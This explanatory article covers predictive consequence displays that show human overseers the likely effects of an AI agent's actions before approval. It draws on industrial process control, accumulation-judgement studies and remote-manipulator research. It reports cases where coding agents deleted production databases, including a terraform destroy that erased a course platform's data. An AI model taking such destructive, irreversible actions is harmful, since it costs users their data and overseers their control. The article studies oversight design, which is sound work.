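# Predictive consequence displays for human overseers of AI agents

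## What an overseer approves, and what a predictive display adds

A predictive consequence display shows a person the likely results of a machine's action before the machine carries it out. Engineers first developed such displays for people controlling vehicles and other machinery that responds well after a command is given. The idea is now also applied to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, sending messages or buying things. An agent's overseer is the person who can approve, refuse, correct or stop those actions. Very often the overseer is the user, who wants the task finished and has to judge whether each step is safe.

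### Where an agent stops to ask

An agent works in a loop. It observes what it can of its surroundings (a screen, a list of files, the output of the last command), updates its picture of the task, chooses one action, carries it out and starts again from the result. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, represents the choice as π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). At step t, the agent selects action aₜ based on its internal state hₜ, its latest observation oₜ, the user's goal g and a set of constraints c. The observation is always partial because windows change while the agent is planning, and a tool's state may become visible only after the agent uses it.

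A human overseer approves an action after the agent has chosen it and before the agent carries it out. For example, Anthropic's documentation for its programming agent, Claude Code, reproduces the prompt that appears before the agent runs a project's tests. The prompt shows a one-line description, "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, a notice that the command requires approval, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can approve the command, approve it and stop being asked about commands of that form, approve it and switch to automatic review, or refuse. Most commands that only read, such as listing a directory, run without a prompt.

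Fewer of these prompts now reach users, because in August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. A classifier now checks each action in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97 per cent of permission prompts, though they rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans. The high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless, but in a study of 1,053 paid testers, most also approved a plainly dangerous command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers use) themselves, so the decisions left to humans are likely to include those with the most at stake.

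### What the prompt leaves out

The command `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file lists under the name "test". If the agent rewrote that file earlier, the same command now runs a different program, but the approval prompt looks the same. This is a small example of a cumulative effect, which results from several actions together and can't be seen in any one of them.

Later effects are also missing. A test run can fill a database with dummy records, or send real email if someone left a live address in a settings file. The "don't ask again" answer saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository, so the user is also approving commands that the agent has not yet written.

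The text of a command also doesn't show whether anyone can undo it. Until the spring of 2026, the cloud host Railway kept a storage volume for 48 hours after a person deleted it from the dashboard, but erased it immediately when a program sent the same request through the API. Abdelwahab explains the difference in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's account of an agent that had deleted a customer's live database through the API. Railway recovered the data, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirmed that the 48-hour delay now covers both routes. Someone reading the original request would have seen the volume's identification number, but not which rule applied.

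An approver has to supply all this from memory. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that good oversight means judging each decision as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the agent's goals, current state, earlier actions and the rest of its plan. It is a position paper, not an experiment, but the list fairly describes the information missing from `npm test`.

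### The loss of a course database

On 26 February 2026 an agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, while its founder, Grigorev, was working on a different website. He describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure by comparing a written configuration with a "state file", its record of what already exists. The state file was on his old computer, so Terraform began to create everything again. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, realised this made no sense and stopped the run.

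The agent then started deleting the duplicates, and Grigorev fetched an archive from the old computer to help it tell new resources from old ones. He did not notice when the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent proposed running `terraform destroy`, on the grounds that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought "that looked logical" and let it run. But the state file now described the course platform, so the command deleted two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he could not see, and restored it 24 hours later.

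Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, while the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in its register of AI incidents, attributes it to overreliance and insufficient safeguards. Both explanations are correct but incomplete. The swapped state file matters most to an approver because it changed what a command would do before the agent had proposed it. Terraform can list what a `destroy` will remove, and with the old state file that list would have included the production database. Grigorev now reads every such list himself and runs the commands by hand.

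### Supervisory control and predictive displays

Engineers were studying this division of labour, which they call supervisory control, long before there were AI agents. A person sets goals and monitors while a machine carries out the detailed actions. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, identifies it in power plants, modern aircraft and military command systems. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) divides the supervisor's work into planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, noticing when it fails or finishes, intervening, and learning from what happened. Approving an agent's action is part of monitoring and intervening, except that the machine waits for an answer.

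A predictive display shows the expected future state of a system, computed from a model of it. Clark, Banks and colleagues wanted such displays for reactor operators. Their paper, *Advanced Display Concepts in Nuclear Control Rooms*, explains the mechanism using a description by Kelley, who invented the display. Instruments on the real system feed its present condition into a model that runs much faster than real time. The screen shows the state the model reaches, and the cycle repeats with fresh readings. In Kelley's example, the model restarts 50 times a second and runs at 500 times normal speed, so each 0.02-second cycle covers about 10 seconds of the future (0.02 × 500 = 10). Those 10 seconds are the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead a forecast reaches.

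Two details of this old design carry over to agents. The model has to assume something about what the operator will do during those 10 seconds, and the forecast no longer applies if the operator does something else. The design also has an off-line mode, in which the operator tries a control movement on the model alone and connects the control to the real system only when satisfied with the predicted result. Similarly, a consequence preview is a predictive display for one action proposed by an AI agent, shown before the action runs.

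Clark and colleagues distinguish predictive displays from command displays, which show the operator what control movement to make but not the state of the system. A green "safe to approve" label on an agent's request is a command display in this sense. The label may well be correct, but it gives the overseer nothing to compare with what they already know.

Microsoft's *Pattern 16A*, a design guideline for AI products, similarly recommends describing or simulating the consequences of a user's action beforehand when stakes are high and the action can't easily be undone. This covers approvals, since approving is itself a user action. The guideline also warns against setting vague or misleading expectations, and that risk depends a good deal on where the preview comes from.

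### Three sources of a preview

Suppose an agent assigned to cut a company's storage bill asks to delete a cloud folder called `exports-old`. An invoicing program reads tax tables from the folder every night, and the public website loads some of its pictures from there, though the folder's name makes it sound unused.

The easiest preview to produce is computed from recorded facts. A program looks up the folder's size, the accounts that have read from it in the past 30 days and the recovery settings, and prints the result: 4,000 files, two services reading, recoverable for 48 hours. This involves no guesswork, and here it would probably be enough to make an overseer refuse. Claude Code already has a check of this type. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, Anthropic supplies the repository's current status to the classifier, though not to the user. Such a preview can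 show only what has been recorded. A program that reads the folder once a quarter may not appear in a 30-day log, and the log doesn't show what the invoicing program does when it cannot find its tables.

A dry run goes further by running the action in a copy of the environment, or in a mode that changes nothing. The change-nothing mode gives an exact list of the files that would be deleted, including any the agent included by mistake, but it shows only the direct effect. With a full copy, someone can delete the folder there, start the invoicing program and watch it fail. This is strong evidence about the programs in the copy, but not about a business partner who downloads from the real folder, or about the quarterly program unless somebody thinks to run it. A dry run can also be wrong because the record it starts from is wrong, as Terraform's was when the state file was missing. Grigorev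 caught that error because the output was absurd to anyone who knew that the infrastructure already existed, but a subtler error might have gone unnoticed.

The third source is a forecast by a world model, often a language model, which predicts the state that will follow from the action. Given the request and some of the company's code and documents, it might predict that tonight's invoices will fail, that customers will receive them late and that the website will show blank pictures. Only this kind of preview can cover effects that no log records and no copy contains, such as how customers react next week. But the model can invent a service that does not exist or overlook one that does, and the sentence on the screen looks much the same in both cases. A forecast written by the agent itself can also repeat the mistake behind its proposal. If the agent proposed the deletion because it thought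 the folder was unused, it will probably predict that nothing will break.

The three combine well, since the log can confirm or contradict a forecast's claims about services. But an overseer needs to see which source each statement came from, because "two services read this folder" and "customers will receive invoices late" shouldn't be trusted equally.

### Plans and explanations

Approval screens often show a plan or an explanation, and overseers can easily mistake either for a preview. In the folder example, the plan is to list the files, delete the folder, and update the cost report. The explanation is that no one has edited these files for fourteen months. Both can be true even if the invoices then fail to go out.

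Research on people working with robots makes the same separation. The review *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) sorts what an agent can show a person into three levels: its current state, goals and plans; its reasoning; and its projected outcomes, with their likelihood and uncertainty. Grigorev had the first two, because the agent named the command it was going to run and gave a sensible reason for it. He lacked the third, a list of what would be gone afterwards. Plans seem especially easy to mistake for predictions of outcomes. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, but knowing what the agent will do still leaves developers to work out the consequences.

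One experiment in the 2018 review tested whether the third level adds anything. Participants scanned a simulated battlefield for threats while monitoring a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. When the robot's display included predicted outcomes as well as plans and reasons, participants understood the robot's reasoning better, predicted its future state better, and trusted it more. The effects were modest, and adding the robot's uncertainty brought no further gain. Participants didn't have to approve or refuse any actions, so the study doesn't show whether the extra trust would have led to better choices.

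### Better decisions or more confidence

Three terms describe how that trust can go wrong. Automation bias is following a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. Complacency is checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Overtrust is relying on a system more than its reliability justifies. Researchers do not always distinguish between these terms, and in the 2018 review, automation bias is a form of overtrust. In the folder example, an overseer exhibits automation bias by approving on a forecast of "no effect" despite a log showing two services, and is complacent if they have stopped opening the log.

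Sheridan offers a way to quantify the danger. He distinguishes knowledge, which means having specific expectations about the world, from calibration, which is how well those expectations match the truth. Suppose the deletion has four possible outcomes: nothing breaks, invoicing stops, the website loses its pictures, or both services fail. An overseer with no idea which will happen gives each a probability of 1/4, which is 2 bits of uncertainty (log₂ 4). A preview then forecasts that nothing will break, and the overseer raises the probability of that outcome to 97 per cent and lowers each of the others to 1 per cent. Uncertainty falls to about 0.24 bits, whether the forecast is right or wrong.

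Calibration, by contrast, can end up worse with a preview than without one. One of Sheridan's measures of miscalibration is the relative entropy, Σ q log(q/p), where p is the overseer's probability for each outcome and q is the true one. With the preview, the score drops from 2 bits to about 0.04 if nothing breaks, but rises to 6.6 if both services fail. If the overseer had ruled that failure out completely, the score would be infinite, and Sheridan argues that no later evidence could correct the belief by ordinary updating.

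Every predictive display should be tested for whether it improves overseers' decisions or only makes overseers more confident in them. Asking overseers how sure they feel can't settle this. A display improves decisions if people who see the preview refuse more of the harmful actions, and approve more of the harmless ones, than people who see only the prompt.

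## How people misjudge accumulating effects in slow systems

How much a consequence preview can help depends on how well overseers judge without one. Most people are poor at judging effects that build up slowly, even when they can read every figure in front of them. Researchers have found this with simple graphs and with simulated fisheries and reindeer pastures. Engineers met a related difficulty in steelworks and chemical plants, and tried to overcome it by showing operators a forecast of the plant's condition.

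### Stocks, flows and delays

A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down over time, such as the water in a bath or the files in an archive. A flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves it. If S(t) is the stock on day t, then:

S(t+1) = S(t) + inflow − outflow

The stock rises when the inflow exceeds the outflow and falls when the inflow is smaller. It can therefore keep rising while the inflow shrinks, as long as the inflow is still larger than the outflow.

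Suppose a company's archive holds 90 GB of server logs and gains 4 GB a day. An AI agent told to control storage costs asks every morning to delete the oldest 5 GB. The archive shrinks by a net 1 GB a day, so it holds 60 GB after 30 days and is empty after 90. The request on day 89 looks the same as the one on day 1, so an overseer who found the first reasonable sees no new reason to refuse.

The harm can begin long before the archive is empty. At 4 GB a day, 90 GB holds 22.5 days of history. If the security team needs at least 10 days of logs to trace a break-in, the archive must hold at least 40 GB. It drops below that on day 51, although it never shrinks by more than 1 GB in a day.

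A delay is the time between an action and its effect, or between the effect and the moment somebody can see it. Suppose the storage provider keeps deleted files for seven days before it removes them. The outflow on any day is then whatever the overseer approved a week earlier:

S(t+1) = S(t) + inflow(t) − approved deletions(t − 7)

For the first week the archive gains 4 GB a day and loses nothing, so the storage gauge climbs from 90 to 118 GB. An overseer watching the gauge might conclude that the agent is deleting too little. But seven approved requests to delete a total of 35 GB haven't taken effect yet. Without that data, the archive would hold 83 GB. If the overseer starts refusing requests on day 8, the 35 GB will still disappear unless someone cancels the pending deletions. Railway's 48-hour hold on deleted volumes similarly leaves time to undo a mistake but postpones permanent deletion.

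### The department store task

Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, tested whether people can work out a stock from its flows. Their first participants were 173 graduate students in a course at MIT, all of whom had studied calculus. Each student received a graph showing how many people entered and how many left a department store each minute over half an hour. The students had to say when the most people entered, when the most people left, when the store was fullest and when it was emptiest.

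The last two questions need no arithmetic. More people enter than leave until minute 13, when this reverses, so the store is fullest at minute 13. The gap between the lines covers twice as much area after minute 13 as before it, which means the store loses twice as many people as it had gained, so it is emptiest at minute 30.

Nearly everyone could read the graph, with 96 per cent correctly identifying when the most people entered and 95 per cent when the most left. But only 44 per cent knew when the store was fullest, and 31 per cent when it was emptiest. The most common mistake was to choose the minute with the largest net flow. About 29 per cent thought the store was fullest at minute 8, when it was filling fastest, and a similar share thought it was emptiest at minute 17, when it was emptying fastest.

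Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows. Someone who reasons this way about the log archive would see a steady request for 5 GB and expect a steady archive. The researchers saw almost exactly this error in a smaller experiment with 37 undergraduates at George Mason University. The students had to write down how many people were in a store each minute if it started empty and, every minute, 10 people entered and 5 left. The right answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Eighteen of the 37 got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5 every time.

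### Whether graphs, incentives or feedback help

To test whether the graph was too complicated, Cronin and colleagues cut the data from 30 minutes to 12, kept the numbers small and gave the same figures to a later class of MIT students in four formats.

| Format | Students | Correct on when the store was fullest | Correct on when it was emptiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line graph | 63 | 52% | 41% |
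| Bar graph | 64 | 69% | 55% |
| Table of numbers | 78 | 54% | 45% |
| Written sentences | 59 | 47% | 42% |

Students with the simpler line graph did not do significantly better than the first class did with the longer one. Bar graphs may help a little. Students using them were better at identifying the minute when the store was fullest than students using line graphs, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Changing the story did not produce a clear gain either. When 47 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University answered questions about a store, a bathtub or the distance between two cars, only about a quarter got the stock questions right. Each group had only 13 to 18 members, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from a familiar story.

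To test incentives, the researchers told 32 students at George Mason that they could leave as soon as all four answers were correct, but would otherwise have to stay for up to an hour. On the first attempt, 16 per cent correctly identified the fullest minute and 13 per cent the emptiest. In a comparison group without this incentive, 19 per cent identified the fullest minute and 22 per cent the emptiest.

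An experimenter also told the 32 students which of their answers were wrong, without explaining why, and the students tried again. Of the 27 who had missed the fullest minute, only four got it right on the second attempt. By the sixth attempt the totals had reached 81 and 84 per cent, and they rose no further. These figures may overstate the students' understanding, because anyone can eventually find the right minute by ruling out the wrong ones. Many students were astonished to hear that their first answers were wrong. An overseer approving deletions may be just as confident, and has no examiner to mark each decision.

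Practice with the calculation was somewhat more promising. The 37 undergraduates who counted people minute by minute then read a second graph, and 27 per cent found the minute with the most people and 38 per cent the minute with the fewest. An earlier group without the exercise had scored 8 and 16 per cent on a similar graph. Neither difference quite reached statistical significance, and nearly all the correct answers came from students who had counted correctly.

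Part of the error may also come from the wording of the questions, which ask for a particular minute and so draw attention to the peaks in the graph instead of the gap between the lines. The answer sheet also has a box for "can't be determined". In the first experiment, 17 per cent ticked it when asked for the minute with the most people in the store, and 25 per cent when asked for the minute with the fewest. This is a reasonable answer if someone thinks the question requires the actual number of people, since the graph does not show how many were there at the start. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* reports an experiment with 400 participants that found the same failure but also identified several variables that can influence answers to the department store task.

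Cronin and colleagues ran a further experiment that avoids the wording problem. They asked 282 MIT students to draw a graph of the number of people in the store instead of naming minutes or ticking a box. The right shape was drawn by 54 per cent. Success ranged from 83 per cent when both flows were constant to 19 per cent when the inflow followed an S-shaped curve, and 71 per cent of the wrong drawings copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow. The wording probably lowers scores, but many people hold the mistaken belief however they are asked.

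The log archive also has a constant inflow and a larger constant outflow, so given the 83 per cent result, a technically trained overseer who could see both flows would probably realise that the archive was shrinking. But the approval prompt shows only the 5 GB going out, not the 4 GB coming in or the 90 GB already there. Even an overseer who understands accumulation perfectly cannot tell from the prompt whether the archive is shrinking.

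### Managing a stock over many rounds

People who manage a stock repeatedly have a chance to correct their mistakes, unlike the students who had a single graph. Moxnes tested this kind of management in *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*. Participants set the number of reindeer allowed in a simulated district where earlier overgrazing had badly depleted the lichen the animals eat. The lichen is the stock, its growth is the inflow and grazing is the outflow. Every participant erred towards over-exploitation.

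Moxnes attributes this mainly to static mental models, meaning that people thought as if each herd size went with a fixed amount of lichen. On that view, a smaller herd should be enough to restore the lichen. In fact the lichen keeps shrinking as long as the reindeer eat more than grows, and it recovers only if the herd is small enough to eat less. Similarly, cutting the agent's daily deletion from 5 GB to 4.5 GB would make the archive last twice as long, but it would still run out.

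Industry experience does not seem to prevent such errors. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, each managed a simulated fish stock that nobody had fished before. Each had exclusive rights to the stock, so they had no competitors to race against. They still built an average of 60 per cent more fishing capacity than they needed, and reduced the stock to 15 per cent below the best level.

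*Challenges for sustainability* (Moxnes, 2023) links overinvestment and depletion of this kind to a "wait and see" heuristic, which people use repeatedly because it takes little effort. The heuristic is sensible when results come quickly and people can reverse them, but it fails when most of the damage happens before the first visible sign of trouble. An overseer who approves an agent's request and checks the storage gauge afterwards is using this heuristic, and with the seven-day delay the gauge would show no problem throughout the first week.

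### Running the plant ahead of time

In a chemical works, many of the stocks are physical tanks that operators have to keep from overflowing or running dry. *Developments in Predictive Displays for Discrete and Continuous Tasks* (Goillau, 1978), a doctoral thesis on industrial process control, describes a forecasting program that the chemicals company ICI was developing for an ammonia soda plant. The program was to predict the levels in five storage tanks up to 12 hours ahead. An operator could enter a change in the plant's throughput and see its effect on the tanks as a graph or a table. It could also help find a way to shut down the plant without emptying or overfilling any tank.

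Such a program does the adding up that many students got wrong in the department store task, whereas ordinary trend displays leave it to the operator. According to *Comparing Rate-of-Change Cues in Trend Displays for a Process Control System* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2011), operators use the rate of change to anticipate problems but have to infer it from a plot of past readings. The study examined whether displaying the rate directly would help. Later work, including *Predictive Displays for a Process-Control Schematic Interface* (Yin, Wickens and colleagues, 2015), turned to predictions for schematic displays. The difference between showing a rate and showing a prediction matters for accumulating effects because a stock's rate of change is only its net flow. Someone who sees the rate alone still has to work out where the stock will end up.

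Forecasting models differ in how much they take into account. The simplest extends recent readings and uses no information about the plant. If x is the present reading and r is its rate of change, a straight-line forecast for h seconds ahead is x + hr. A better model also includes how the plant responds to its controls, so it can allow for a heater that takes a minute to warm up. The most complete models add outside influences, to the extent that these can be programmed in advance.

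A straight-line forecast for the log archive is exact if the agent deletes 5 GB every day. If the agent instead asks to delete 5 GB on the first day and then 0.1 GB more each day than the day before, a forecast from the first day's figures still gives 60 GB after 30 days, but the archive will hold only 16.5 GB.

Goillau distinguishes this kind of error from uncertainty in the inputs. A correct model can still give a bad forecast if its inputs are unreliable. In the archive example, the equation for the stock is correct, but the servers might produce an average of anywhere from 3 to 5 GB of logs a day. With deletions fixed at 5 GB a day, the archive would hold between 30 and 90 GB after 30 days. A single forecast line ending at 60 GB would hide that range.

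### Scheduling with uncertain arrivals

Goillau first tested prediction horizons on students scheduling a simulated steelworks. Ingots arrived at irregular times, and the students had to assign each to one of four furnaces, called soaking pits. Two pits needed 10 minutes to heat an ingot, one needed 15 and one 20, and each took another three minutes to unload. The students aimed to have a hot ingot ready every five minutes, give or take a minute. They could try an ingot in a pit on the screen, see when it would be ready, and change the plan before committing. The full screen covered the next 35 minutes.

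Seeing further ahead helped when the arrival times were certain. Students made 40 per cent more scheduling errors when they could see only a quarter of the screen. They did worse when the arrival times were uncertain and the screen showed a range of possible times for each ingot. On average they did best with a 20-minute view, though the statistical analysis did not confirm this optimum.

Performance improved again when Goillau made the arrivals even less certain, because students stopped using the display in the intended way. A moderately unreliable forecast seems to have hurt performance more than a very unreliable one, perhaps because students still trusted it enough to plan around it. Showing the range of arrival times did not prevent this.

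A second scheduling experiment used job data from a real workshop. Students arranged wooden blocks, each representing a job, on a board that served as the machines' timetable. The arrivals were certain this time, and reducing how far ahead students could plan lowered machine use by 6 per cent. Evidently, even a wooden board can serve as a predictive display if it lets people lay out the consequences of a plan before they commit to it.

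### Keeping two meters within limits

Goillau compared good and bad models of continuous processes. In a pilot study, students ran a simulated chemical reactor with a forecast that extended the recent readings without smoothing out their random fluctuations. These students produced less than students with no forecast. The forecast turned small fluctuations in the readings into large swings in the predicted line, so it gave students worse guidance than their own judgement.

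In the main laboratory experiment, which was simpler, fifteen students used manual controls to keep two meter pointers within set limits. Each control affected its pointer through what amounted to three accumulations in a row, so a movement that looked right at first could easily send the pointer too far. According to earlier research that Goillau cites, such systems are difficult because of a conceptual problem, not slow reactions, since the control movement needed looks quite unlike the response the operator immediately sees. The students in the department store task faced a similar mismatch between a flow and its stock.

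In some trials, the students saw no forecast. In others, they saw a predicted path of up to 30 seconds, based on either a smoothed extension of recent readings or an exact model of the simulated process. Pointers spent up to 40 per cent less time outside the limits with the simple forecast and up to 70 per cent less with the exact one.

The exact model was clearly better than the simple forecast in the faster versions of the process, where the pointer responded within a few seconds. In the slowest version, where the pointer took about 15 seconds to respond, the two forecasts led to similar results, though students with the simple forecast had to work the controls harder.

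Random disturbances made the exact model's long forecasts less useful, especially when the process was fast. The predicted line included information about the disturbances, but it became less accurate further ahead, and students found its middle and end misleading. The disturbances affected the simple forecast much less, probably because it responded slowly and so filtered out some of the noise.

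Most of the students said they did not notice that the level of disturbance varied between trials, and all but one said they steered by the far end of the predicted line, where a forecast is usually least reliable. An overseer reading a 90-day projection may likewise look first at the last figure.

Goillau concluded that the prediction horizon should be roughly proportional to the system's response time. If the forecast is too short, it ends before the effect of an action appears, and if it is too long, it includes predictions the operator should not trust. Goillau attributes earlier researchers' conflicting conclusions about the best horizon to differences in the speed, models and disturbances of the systems they studied.

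### A chemical reactor with experienced operators

The last experiment tested the simple forecast at Warren Spring, a government laboratory, with operators who knew the equipment well. The "batch kettle" was a real 90-gallon vessel with pumps, valves and a control room, but it held water instead of chemicals, and a computer simulated the reaction. The operators had to keep the temperature near 60°C and the acidity near pH 7. Temperature is a kind of stock here, because the kettle accumulates heat from the reaction and loses it to the cooling water.

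Eight operators ran the kettle both with and without a forecast, which was of temperature for four of them and pH for the other four. The display was a modified pen recorder, in which one pen drew the present reading and three more marked straight-line forecasts for 10, 20 and 30 seconds ahead. The four pens lined up when the reading was steady and spread out when it was about to change.

With temperature forecasts, the average profit on a batch rose from £80 to £138, calculated from the value of the product and the cost of materials, energy and time. All four operators improved, and the difference was statistically significant. With pH forecasts, the average rose only from £70 to £78, which could have been chance. Goillau attributes this to temperature changing slowly and smoothly, while pH moved too quickly for a straight-line forecast to be accurate. That explanation fits the results with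 the two meters.

The more distant forecasts were less reliable partly because the computer extrapolated in a straight line. If its estimate of the rate of change is off by e, the forecast for h seconds ahead is off by e × h, so the 30-second pen's error is three times the 10-second pen's. If the rate is itself changing steadily at a, the line also misses by ½ah², which is nine times as large at 30 seconds as at 10. One operator tried to use the pH forecast but lost faith in it because the 30-second pen drifted, and eventually stopped using it.

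How well the display appeared to work also depended on what was measured. Two of the four operators with pH forecasts converted more of the raw materials into product, but earned less profit and let the pH vary more. If Goillau had measured only conversion, the display would have looked better than it was.

The operators thought the temperature forecast was "nice" but of little practical use. Goillau suggests that they may have absorbed the information without realising it. That is possible, but there were only four operators, and they knew when they had the new recorder, so there could be other explanations. The opposite pattern, in which people like a display that does not help them, would be more worrying. Someone who relied on opinions alone would detect neither pattern. Goillau treats the whole programme's statistical results as indicative because the groups were small.

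### Which effects of agent actions have a known model

These experiments are relevant to AI oversight, though no participant supervised an AI agent, because in both settings a person makes or approves a series of small changes and has to judge what they add up to. Cronin and colleagues also never showed participants a computed line for the number of people in the store, so we can only infer, though fairly safely, that a similar line for the log archive would help its overseer.

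Engineers can forecast how a plant will behave because they know its volumes, flow rates and reactions. Some effects of an agent's actions are even easier to forecast because software already counts them. Storage space, spending against a budget and messages sent against a daily limit all follow the stock equation exactly. For the log archive, a preview needs the present size, the daily intake, the size of the request and an assumption about the agent's later requests. It could then show the overseer this message: "If these deletions continue, the archive will fall below 10 days of logs on day 51 and be empty on day 90."

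The least certain part of the preview is its assumption about later requests, just as a plant forecast depends on what the operator does next. A firm limit on daily deletions would make that assumption safer, since the preview could then show the fastest possible decline. The preview also needs to look far enough ahead. A preview of tomorrow's archive size would correctly show 89 GB but wouldn't help the overseer see the problem, while a three-month preview would. The longer preview should show a range if the daily intake varies, and it should give the overseer more than the final number.

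Other effects follow the same equation but have a flow that nobody can predict reliably. When an agent answers customer complaints, tomorrow's queue is today's queue plus new complaints minus those resolved. If the agent closes complaints without solving them, some customers will write again. The company can estimate how many from past records, but the estimate may be wrong once the agent starts using a new kind of reply. A short forecast could still be useful, as a straight line was for the kettle's temperature, if someone keeps checking it against the real queue.

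Some accumulating effects have no model comparable to a plant's. An agent might make 200 small edits to a program, each correct, and leave code that no programmer can easily follow. It might send so many automated reminders that customers stop reading them, including the one about a safety recall. Software can count the edits and reminders, but there is no meter for how much understanding or attention is left, and no established equation for how much each action uses up. Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result are even harder to count because they may have no common unit. A language model can produce a forecast in such cases, but its accuracy over many steps would need testing before an overseer relied on it the way an operator relies on a tank forecast.

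## Remote manipulators and the result of a command shown before it arrives

The operator of a remote manipulator moves a control by hand, and a distant arm follows. Because signals take time to travel, the video shows the arm as it was a moment ago, and each command takes effect a moment later. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) puts the round trip between the Earth and the moon at five to six seconds when the signal passes through a relay satellite. Engineers have needed forecasts of the arm's position since the 1960s, when they were planning to do work in space from the ground. Forecasting where an arm will be in three seconds is far easier than forecasting how many reminders a customer will tolerate.

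### Why continuous control fails

Suppose an operator moves a gripper at 5 cm a second towards a block, with a round-trip delay of three seconds. The operator stops when the screen shows the gripper at the block, but by the time the stop command arrives, the gripper has gone 15 cm too far. The operator then steers back and overshoots in the other direction for the same reason.

A simple equation shows how fast an operator can safely correct. Let x be the gripper's distance from the target and d the round-trip delay. If the operator always moves the gripper back at K times the distance visible on the screen, then:

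dx/dt = −K · x(t − d)

Without a delay, the error shrinks for any positive K, but with a delay of d seconds, the gripper swings more and more widely once K exceeds π/(2d). For a three-second delay the limit is about 0.52, so an operator who tries to remove much more than half the visible error each second makes the error grow. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* describes the same problem as a limit on how quickly the whole control loop can respond. According to *Time-delayed operation of a telerobot via geosynchronous relay*, a delay of more than a few hundred milliseconds compromises control.

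Operators usually cope with the delay by making a movement, stopping, and waiting for the picture to catch up before making the next one. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, called this "move-and-wait" and found that most operators adopted it spontaneously. The habit is so strong that in *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study related to remote surgery, the experimenters had to impose a time limit and a set pace to stop people from pausing.

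### What the waiting costs

Move-and-wait is stable but slow. If a task takes T₀ seconds without a delay and needs N pauses to check the picture, it takes roughly:

T = T₀ + N × d

A six-second task with 12 corrections therefore takes about 48 seconds with a 3.5-second delay (6 + 12 × 3.5). Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, had already found that they could sometimes use delay-independent measurements to predict how long a simple task would take with a delay. Ferrell later made accurate predictions for complex tasks too.

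McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, tested much longer delays. Three people, including McCandlish, used knobs and switches to pick up a block on a computer screen and put it in a narrow hole. Each completed the task ten times at each delay. One person's results fit the formula quite well if N is 11.

| Delay | Average time | Estimate (91 + 11 × delay) |
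|---|---|---|
| None | 91 s | 91 s |
| 3.2 s | 127 s | 126 s |
| 8.0 s | 198 s | 179 s |
| 12.8 s | 230 s | 232 s |

The 11 comes from these same figures, so the table supports only the roughly linear relationship, not the number itself. From no delay to the longest delay, the other two people's times rose by the equivalent of about 13 and 17 pauses.

Black had three students operate a real arm, which none of them had done before. They practised for four and a half hours, then stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and lowered a plate over a peg. In half of the 360 trials, Black delayed the video 3.5 seconds by recording it on one machine and playing the same tape on another 26 inches away. With the delay, all three students moved the arm and then waited to see the result before moving again, though nobody had told them to. The tasks took about ten times as long as they did without the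 delay, and each wait added slightly more than 3.5 seconds.

The delay hurt precise positioning most. Students could no longer judge depth on the flat screen by moving an object back and forth until it looked right. They also had trouble holding the control still while they waited, and even breathing could move it enough to spoil a careful alignment.

### Drawing the arm ahead of the video

Forecasting a command's result can reduce how often an operator has to stop and check, though no display can shorten the signal's travel time. *Review of Teleoperator Research* (Sheridan, 1984) describes a display that lays a line drawing of the arm over the delayed video.

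Suppose the signal takes one second in each direction, and the operator moves the control to send the arm 10 cm to the right. The command goes to the real arm and to a computer model of it at the same time. The model responds at once, so the drawing moves 10 cm to the right while the arm in the video stays where it was. After one second, the real arm receives the command and moves to the position in the drawing. After another second, the video of that movement reaches the operator, and the arm in the video lines up with the drawing if the operator has not moved the control again.

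The operator can therefore steer the drawing through several movements before pausing to check the video. If this reduced the 12 pauses in the earlier example to four, the task would take about 20 seconds (6 + 4 × 3.5) instead of 48.

Sheridan reports that the display reliably shortened a variety of manipulation tasks with delays of one to three seconds, by "50-150 percent". A task cannot become more than 100 per cent shorter, so the figure may mean that tasks took 50 to 150 per cent longer without the display. If so, the display cut completion times by 33 to 60 per cent.

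The drawing has an advantage over Kelley's predictive display, which had to assume what the operator would do next. With a two-second round trip, the operator has already sent every command that will affect the drawn position, so the model only has to calculate where those commands will take the arm.

A predictive display of a remote arm does not automatically account for other moving objects, such as a drifting satellite. In a later chapter, *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan suggests that the operator could mark points on such an object in several successive video frames, so that the computer can project its motion too. He also notes that the technique had worked for an arm, but that nobody had yet made it work for an arm on a vehicle that was also moving.

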